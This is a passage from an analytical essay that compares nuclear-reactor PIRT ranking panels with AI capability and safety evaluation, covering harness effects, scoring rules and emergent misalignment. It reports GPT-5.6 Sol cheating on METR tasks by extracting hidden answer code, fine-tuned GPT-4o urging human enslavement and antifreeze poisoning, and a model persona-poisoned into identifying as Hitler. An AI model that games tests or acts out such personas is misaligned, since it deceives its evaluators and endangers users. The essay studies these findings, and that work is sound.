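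The physical balances did make it easier to recover from the mistake. Water in a small leak obeys the same balances as water in a large one, so engineers could study the neglected accidents by extending the codes and building new test rigs on familiar principles. The following year, Japan began a programme with a large-scale model of a Westinghouse-type plant. When researchers find an AI behaviour that nobody had listed, they have no general balance with which to calculate how much it matters compared with the others.

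The objection therefore applies only partly to the PIRT. Since a PIRT scores how well phenomena are understood rather than how likely failures are, opaque decision rules would only lead to many low knowledge scores. An open-ended range of behaviours is a worse problem, because the panel cannot score behaviours that nobody has thought to list.

### A physical system without a predictive theory

Nuclear researchers have also drawn up PIRTs without a good theory to work from, as with the uranium-zirconium fuel that Williams and colleagues examined. After decades of study, the fuel still had no predictive models and had not been qualified for use.

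The researchers nevertheless used their tables to plan further research. They identified ten influences on swelling and on the migration of the alloy's ingredients, including temperature, composition, fission rate, initial porosity and the metal's grain size before irradiation. They also found that earlier work had not adequately separated the effects of temperature, composition and fission rate on the metal's structure, so a new study needed to vary the three independently.

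The conservation laws help even here, since zirconium that leaves one part of the fuel must end up in another, but they do not predict how far it will move. The panel could work without that prediction because it had a short list of influences, each of which a laboratory could measure or control.

Researchers who study neural networks have some of the same advantages, and they can run controlled comparisons more easily than fuel scientists can. They can train two networks that differ in a single respect without waiting for a place in a test reactor or handling radioactive samples. But their results are harder to measure consistently. Swelling is a change in volume, so two competent laboratories that examine the same piece of fuel should get nearly the same figure. Measurements of a model's capabilities can depend a great deal on who does the testing and how.

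## Experiments on how a model is tested

Nobody can test a language model's weights on their own, because they only turn text into probabilities for the next token. A program called a harness gives the model each task, runs any tools it calls, and controls how much of its earlier work stays in its input. Testers also choose the wording of the prompt, the computing budget and the rule for marking answers. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing a capability out of a model, through these choices or extra training.

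A score therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found some very large differences in scores between sensible conditions, so a panel cannot ignore how a model was tested.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Humans can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with humans.

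In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses, using the same weights and games. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The two setups differed in the model's memory. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had built for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

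Astra also has a setting for how much it reasons before it acts. The two best scores come from different settings, so it is fairer to compare along the rows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort the gap is about 36 points. The table also shows that reasoning effort matters more in one harness than in the other. Changing it moved the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Oddly, the lowest score in the Standard harness came from low effort rather than no effort. A panel that used this score as its figure of merit would probably rank reasoning effort as highly important in the Standard harness and unimportant in the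 Provider Adapter.

The Provider Adapter produced better results without higher spending. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 in the Provider Adapter and $26,000 in the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and effort setting that were solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result,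 but ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of this kind, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself published without a caveat. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

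### Three scores from one set of runs

The result can still depend on how testers score the finished runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself runs.

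METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

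An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if testers discard the attempts that involved cheating. The model's 50% horizon is therefore below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours under the other two rules.

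METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding an exploit instead of doing the work, and the resulting figure of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

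The choice also affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol's capabilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion rested largely on evidence from outside the test.

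METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

### Changes to the prompt and answer format

Researchers have known for years that small changes to a prompt can affect a model's results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an earlier finding that formatting could change the score of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

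More recently, in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models exam-style questions preceded by a few solved examples. They changed only the character separating the examples, trying 30 options such as a comma or a hash sign. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Su and colleagues could rank any of the three models first by choosing the separator.

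These were small models, but a Llama model almost nine times larger was no steadier. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". But its average over all separators was 69.3%, so the question mark was probably an unusually bad choice, and most testers would not have chosen it.

Some of this sensitivity to prompt wording may come from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompt templates. Conventional scoring looks for an answer in a fixed format or compares the probabilities of the listed options, and it can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model expressed it. They instead had a second language model judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. With this change, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's scores across templates on a set of science questions fell from 28 percentage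 points to half a point. For four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is good evidence that earlier work exaggerated the problem, although Hua and colleagues did not repeat the separator experiment. They also found that individual answers were still somewhat sensitive to the template. When people checked a sample by hand, the answers under the 12 templates were either all correct or all wrong for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% of a set of very difficult science questions. An average can be stable while some individual answers change, and a safety panel may care about one particular answer.

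Behaviour can be sensitive to format too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 matched items, once as multiple-choice questions and once as open questions. On the items testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in opposite orders in the two formats. GPT-5.2 avoided sycophancy 57.1% of the time with multiple-choice questions and 60.0% with open ones, while Opus avoided it 42.1% and 75.0% of the time. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole test procedure and not to a change in the models' underlying safety.

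No standard correction would fix this, because the same change affects models differently. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which compared four models over 140,000 generated answers, also found that sensitivity to format varies sharply between them.

### Larger budgets and different tools

Most tests stop a model after it has used a set number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, examined what happens when the limit is much higher. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, using the same harness for all of them. Each model did ten runs of every task. In five runs the harness reported whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other five it did not.

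Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, which is generous. The runs with feedback are more realistic for tasks like breaking into a computer, where the attacker finds out whether the attack worked, than for giving medical advice, where the adviser may not find out whether the advice helped.

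AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI also used earlier data on cybersecurity tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the leading models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a tight token limit can understate the difference between generations.

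Like the budget, the design of the harness can affect a model's score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst harness was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, which was wrong for Opus. The 28-point figure needs some caution because it excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. One harness also had different tools from the other two.

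Harnesses do not always make much difference. In Gringras's main experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models, the choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, while the benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the three harnesses changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. That harness split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and usually lost the multiple-choice options. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested. But averages can hide opposite changes. On the sycophancy questions, this harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

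### A worked example of the two scores

Suppose a panel is considering criminals who use one model version to attack 100 small companies. The panel's figure of merit is the number of companies whose files the criminals reach. One row of its table is "the model completes an intrusion without human help". The panel has agreed to rate a phenomenon low in importance if it accounts for fewer than 5 companies, medium for 5 to 25, and high for more than 25. The numbers are invented.

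An intrusion takes ten steps, and the attempt ends if any step fails. In a harness that discards the model's reasoning after each step, the model completes a step 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is

100 × 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 3

The panel scores the row low. In a harness that keeps the reasoning, the model completes a step 95% of the time, and the number becomes

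100 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60

The row now ranks high in importance, although the weights are the same. The change is so large because the harness affects every step and the effects multiply.

The knowledge score changes too. Suppose the panel had seen only the weaker harness, and repeated tests had always given about 3 successes. The panel could easily have called the phenomenon well understood and put its row at the bottom of the research list. The result from the other harness would show that the panel could predict the outcome of one test but did not know how the phenomenon responds to conditions an attacker can change. The knowledge score should therefore have been low, and the row belongs at the top of the list.

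More repetitions in the original harness would have narrowed the statistical error around 3 successes and probably made the panel more confident, but they would not have revealed the mistake.

An AI panel could specify the harness in its scenario, just as the gas-cooled reactor panel sometimes scored fuel blocks and pebbles separately. The AI panel's scores would then be correct for that harness, but anyone with access to the model can write a different one.

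### What a fixed protocol can establish

Reactor measurements also depend on apparatus. A small test rig can lose too much heat through its walls, and a badly placed thermometer can miss the hottest fuel. Engineers deal with this by calibrating instruments, calculating the distortions and using agreed procedures. AI testers can also agree on a procedure and apply it to every model.

A fixed protocol works fairly well for comparing models. ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, gives a meaningful difference between Sol and Astra. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI has limited models to 2.5 million tokens on its cybersecurity tasks for the same reason, while acknowledging that the limit reduces their success. Any fixed protocol is still one choice among many, and *EvalSafetyGap* recommends checking whether a ranking holds when the protocol is reasonably changed.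 If the ranking changes, testers should report it as sensitive to the protocol.

For some rows, a panel may need to test a model only under the conditions in which people use it. To learn how sycophantic a particular product is, the panel should test the model with that product's harness. For a capability that criminals could misuse, the panel needs to know how much a skilled and determined user could get out of the model, which a fixed protocol does not measure.

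Suppose testers try n harnesses and get scores s₁ to sₙ. Let U be the highest score that any harness within an attacker's means could produce. The tests establish only that

U ≥ max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

When a model does a task properly, this shows that it can do the task and raises the lower bound on its ability. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions, so no number of failures can reduce the upper bound, U. Even the lower bound depends on the scoring. METR's figure of more than 270 hours counts as successes some tasks that Sol did not do properly, so it is not a lower bound on Sol's ability to do the tasks properly.

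A reactor panel can often calculate an upper limit without running a test. In the earlier energy balance, decay heat could not raise the heating rate above 20 MW even if all the cooling failed, and engineers could add a separate allowance for heat from chemical reactions. Nobody knows how to calculate a similar limit on how well a neural network would perform with a better harness.

If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score underestimates the model's limit. AISI found this with an early version of Claude Mythos, whose performance in simulated network attacks was still improving at 100 million tokens. A curve that levels off is better evidence that the model is near its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten it. They add that making results comparable does not guarantee that a test brings out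 a model's full ability.

Developers sometimes try to allow for the difference between their own resources and those of people who might misuse a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy that developers should extrapolate from the resources they spend on elicitation to those available to potential misusers. The review supports the principle but notes that the policy could describe those resources in more detail.

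AISI is developing methods to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Such forecasts would help where extra tokens account for the difference in results, as they seem to on the cybersecurity tasks. They would have been less useful for Astra, because its score at maximum effort rose by 36 points in a harness that cost less to run.

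## Experiments on capabilities and behaviours nobody had listed

An AI panel could test every behaviour in its table in a dozen harnesses and still overlook one that isn't in the table. This is one of three ways a list can fail, and reactors provide an example of each. The list may omit a phenomenon, as it would if a reactor team forgot the reaction between zirconium and steam. It may score a phenomenon too low, as happened with small pipe breaks before Three Mile Island. Or it may include two phenomena but omit their combined effect, as when a small pipe break occurs during a loss of outside power.

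Panels can miss an interaction even when they work carefully. Suppose some harm H depends on two quantities x and y:

H = ax + by + cxy

If a panel raises x while y is zero, and then raises y while x is zero, it measures a and b correctly but learns nothing about c. If a and b are small, both rows get low scores, even if c is large.

Experiments on neural networks have produced all three failures. The best-known evidence, on sudden jumps in capability, mostly concerns rows with the wrong score.

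### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion weights. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

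Many of these tasks came from existing benchmarks, so somebody had already listed them. A panel would more likely have scored them wrongly than left them out. For example, Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the redesign. A panel that had accepted the developers' explanation would probably have scored this ability low for every larger model of the same type.

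The survey also reports interactions between training technique and model size. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, lowered the scores of models with 8 billion weights or fewer and raised those of models with about 100 billion. A panel that measured its effect only on small models would have wrongly concluded that it harms large ones too. Other researchers soon made instruction tuning work in smaller models of a different design, so the size threshold was not a fixed property of the technique.

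A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. The probability of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰.

| Probability of each token being right | Expected wrong tokens | Probability of a perfect answer |
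|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but a tester who counts only perfect answers sees scores stay near zero and then jump. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest of these models would score exactly zero about 91% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the original metric but added many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the results still followed the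 predicted pattern.

Wei and colleagues had considered this possibility. On six of their tasks, the loss improved in small models while the usual score stayed near chance. They objected that this improvement did not show at what model size the usual score would jump.

For a safety panel, the all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. Someone with nine correct characters of a ten-character password still can't log in, so the harm can increase suddenly even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to anticipate that increase by tracking the probability of each token, but this is useful only for tasks the panel has already listed.

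### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Some jumps in performance remain even with better metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Performance still rose sharply at a threshold when measured by the probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers.

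Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, proposed an explanation that contradicts both sides. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The runs at a given size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the fraction of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could have found either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

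The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the loss. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy further on news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached the 25% expected from guessing or did better. The distribution of training loss across the copies had a single smooth peak and did not show the split.

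These models were small, and the MMLU result is mostly about learning a format, which a model three times larger learned consistently. Randomness may therefore matter much more for abilities at the edge of a large model's reach than for those well within it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the general picture with another family of small models, trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required.

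A panel usually has only one run of a large model to examine. Suppose 30% of runs at some size acquire a dangerous skill. A panel that tests one run has a 70% chance of finding nothing and giving the row a low score, and the next run may have the skill even if the developer changes only the random seed. Testing ten runs would cut the chance of finding nothing to about 3% (0.7¹⁰), but nobody trains ten copies of a leading model for this purpose.

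Forecasting from smaller models is harder because, according to Zhao and colleagues, a forecaster has to predict both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. They also cite a 2024 finding that some models show an ability earlier if researchers train them directly on the task. Such training could give a panel some warning, but only if the panel has already thought of the task.

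### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A discovery published in February 2025 is a much better example of a missing row. Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, were fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that their dataset paired each of 6,000 programming requests with code that contained a security flaw, and never mentioned the flaws. After training on it, GPT-4o gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested giving him muffins containing antifreeze.

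The researchers named this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the values and goals people want a model to have. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower rate is fairer because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers registered the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards for their interesting results.

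In controls run by Betley and colleagues, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for an educational purpose, so the flawed code alone does not explain the effect. Models trained in other ways not to refuse harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the model trained on insecure code, so a general loss of refusals does not explain it either.

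Betley's account, *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, attributes the discovery largely to luck. The team wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it did so. OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file, and Betley removed suspicious examples until it passed. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so the team might have missed it if the check had been slightly stricter. Betley later asked the model, for no reason he can recall, how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself surprisingly low. One of the questions the team asked next, in its final wording, gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asks it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

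Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow harmful training would have broad effects. This account is secondhand and deserves limited weight, although it fits with how surprised the discoverers were. Even if safety researchers had long expected training to generalise in strange ways, a panel could not have scored such a vague expectation for importance or designed an experiment to test it.

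### How well the finding holds up

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone trying to catch bad data by reading it.

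The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for wrong answers instead of giving it examples of them. It did not appear in a more realistic case, where models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

Measured rates of emergent misalignment vary widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those subjects. The results of the largest replication are much less alarming. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions each of GPT-4o and 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and compared them. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, did so with both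 random seeds tried. Three others did so with only one seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They therefore call it an avoidable artefact of too much training. Stopping early seems like good advice, but developers will not know when to stop unless somebody has already listed the behaviour as one to check for.

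Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also questioned how easily further training reverses it. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code, but Rao and colleagues found that apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. A panel could reasonably add emergent misalignment to its table, but should probably give it a low or medium knowledge score. It might also need several rows. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately because fine-tuned models can go wrong in qualitatively different ways.

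### Harmless parts and a harmful combination

In the leading explanation, emergent misalignment is a missed interaction between a model's original training and its fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components called features. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on narrow bad data strengthens the bad ones.

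Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

A panel in 2024 could easily have had one row for villains in the training text and another for mistakes in fine-tuning data. Neither looks very dangerous alone. The harm comes from their interaction, the cxy term in the earlier formula. Readers of the panel's table would have had no warning of it. Whether the panel missed a phenomenon or an interaction depends partly on how it had drawn its rows.

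Another Truthful AI experiment isolates the interaction more cleanly. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans describes adding 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. All of them matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began identifying as him. A reviewer scoring the facts one at a time would have given each one a low score. Checking every pair would have taken 4,005 comparisons and probably would not have helped, because two such facts are not enough to identify anyone.

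Sometimes the trigger is missing from the list. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences with no malicious content. After this fine-tuning, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) to questions from the original experiment were misaligned. Fine-tuning on preferences for scatological material gave a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Both rates are close to some reported for deliberately malicious data.

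The effect of a safety measure can also depend on context. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that developers use in production. The mitigations reduced misalignment, but what remained became conditional on particular triggers, some of them entirely benign prompts. A panel that then tested only ordinary prompts would see the improvement and might lower the row's importance rating too far.

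### Forecasting a behaviour that has a name

Once a behaviour has been listed, researchers can try to predict it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour. The forecasters had to predict the results for the five most capable models on datasets they had not seen, which is close to what a panel would need.

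Leading AI models did about as well as chance at this. On a set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into parts. An AI auditor read the dataset, and from its report they scored how coherently the data encouraged a particular misbehaviour and how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour of any kind. They used a simple statistical formula to combine these scores with how often that misbehaviour had emerged in earlier experiments and how prone the model was to it before training. The formula's predictions were right 69.7% of the time. They also beat those of a forecaster that was given the results of training weaker models on the same data, so testing weaker models was not the best available way to predict misbehaviour.

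The formula relied almost entirely on the score for misbehaviour of any kind. This fits the persona explanation, in which bad data shifts the model's general character. Some of the relevant information may also be in the model before fine-tuning, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity at that stage could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

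These results are promising for a panel's knowledge scores, although Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and the benefits of their method in open conversation were unclear. The results concern the effects of fine-tuning, not the new capabilities of larger models. The method also requires a name for each behaviour, so a kind of misbehaviour outside the sixteen already named would get no forecast.

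### Reactor panels also revise their lists

Defenders of the PIRT can reasonably reply that reactor panels miss phenomena too, as the differences between their lists suggest, but correct the lists and keep the method. AI researchers corrected their own lists quickly once they knew about emergent misalignment. Within about eighteen months they had controls, a likely mechanism, evidence that large models are more susceptible, and a partly successful forecaster.

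On this view, the two fields differ only in how often researchers are surprised. Comparing two panels' lists gives a rough estimate of how many phenomena both have missed. Suppose the panels independently list 40 and 50 phenomena, with 30 in common. The second panel found three quarters of the first panel's phenomena, so it probably found about three quarters of all phenomena. The total is then about 50/0.75, or 67. The panels listed 60 distinct phenomena, so about 7 are missing. With only 10 in common, the same reasoning gives a total of 200, with 120 missing. Nobody has published such a comparison for a leading AI model, but the Japanese panel on crack detection found that its list mostly matched a European one.

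This estimate assumes that the panels do not tend to miss the same phenomena. Before Betley's experiment, apparently nobody had listed the possibility that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile to humans, so two panels could have produced identical lists and both missed it.

Reactor engineers can also share blind spots, but an unlisted source of heat shows up as a mismatch in the energy balance even if nobody was looking for it. A test of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's programming would have shown the insecure code the researchers had trained it to write, with no mismatch to explain.

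Omissions in reactor and neural network rankings differ only in how often they occur, but the way a panel discovers them is different in kind. Betley's team nearly missed the behaviour even after the model had rated its own alignment low. They next asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. A panel with a row for dangerous requests would have recorded the refusal as a pass.

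## The record across model versions

Even if a panel finds the right rows and tests each one in several harnesses, its scores describe only one model version, and the developer may release the next version before the panel finishes its report. This matters more when models change quickly relative to the panel's pace, and when less of the table carries over to the next version.

### Seven months and seven weeks

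One of the NRC's latest ranking exercises, run from October 2023 to March 2024, concerned uranium fuel that stays in the reactor longer than usual. Such fuel can crumble, and if the cladding bursts in an accident, fragments can escape into the coolant. According to the NRC's *Summary of the March 21, 2024, Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Table Panel*, the panel met in December and January, then again in March to complete the report. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, Dispersal* (Palazov, Bolger et al., 2024), published that May, scores the importance of each phenomenon, the level of knowledge about it and the related uncertainty.

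That is about seven months from start to publication. An earlier exercise on several new kinds of fuel in severe accidents took about as long. But the one on chromium-coated cladding took place in April 2019 and had a final report by June, so a panel with a narrow question can work much faster.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to track progress in AI. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found in July 2026 that no later model had led for even a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI also found that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would be replaced about four times during a panel that took seven months.

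People keep using a model after it is no longer the most capable, so a table about it could still be useful. The difficulty is greater for a panel studying the most capable models, where new dangers are most likely to turn up first.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its testers use a small set of tasks to choose a harness, launch about a thousand runs on a larger set, fix whatever breaks, and check the results for cheating. METR cannot do this for every release. Its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026.

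### How the time horizon works

METR pays skilled programmers to do each of its tasks and usually takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this type is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

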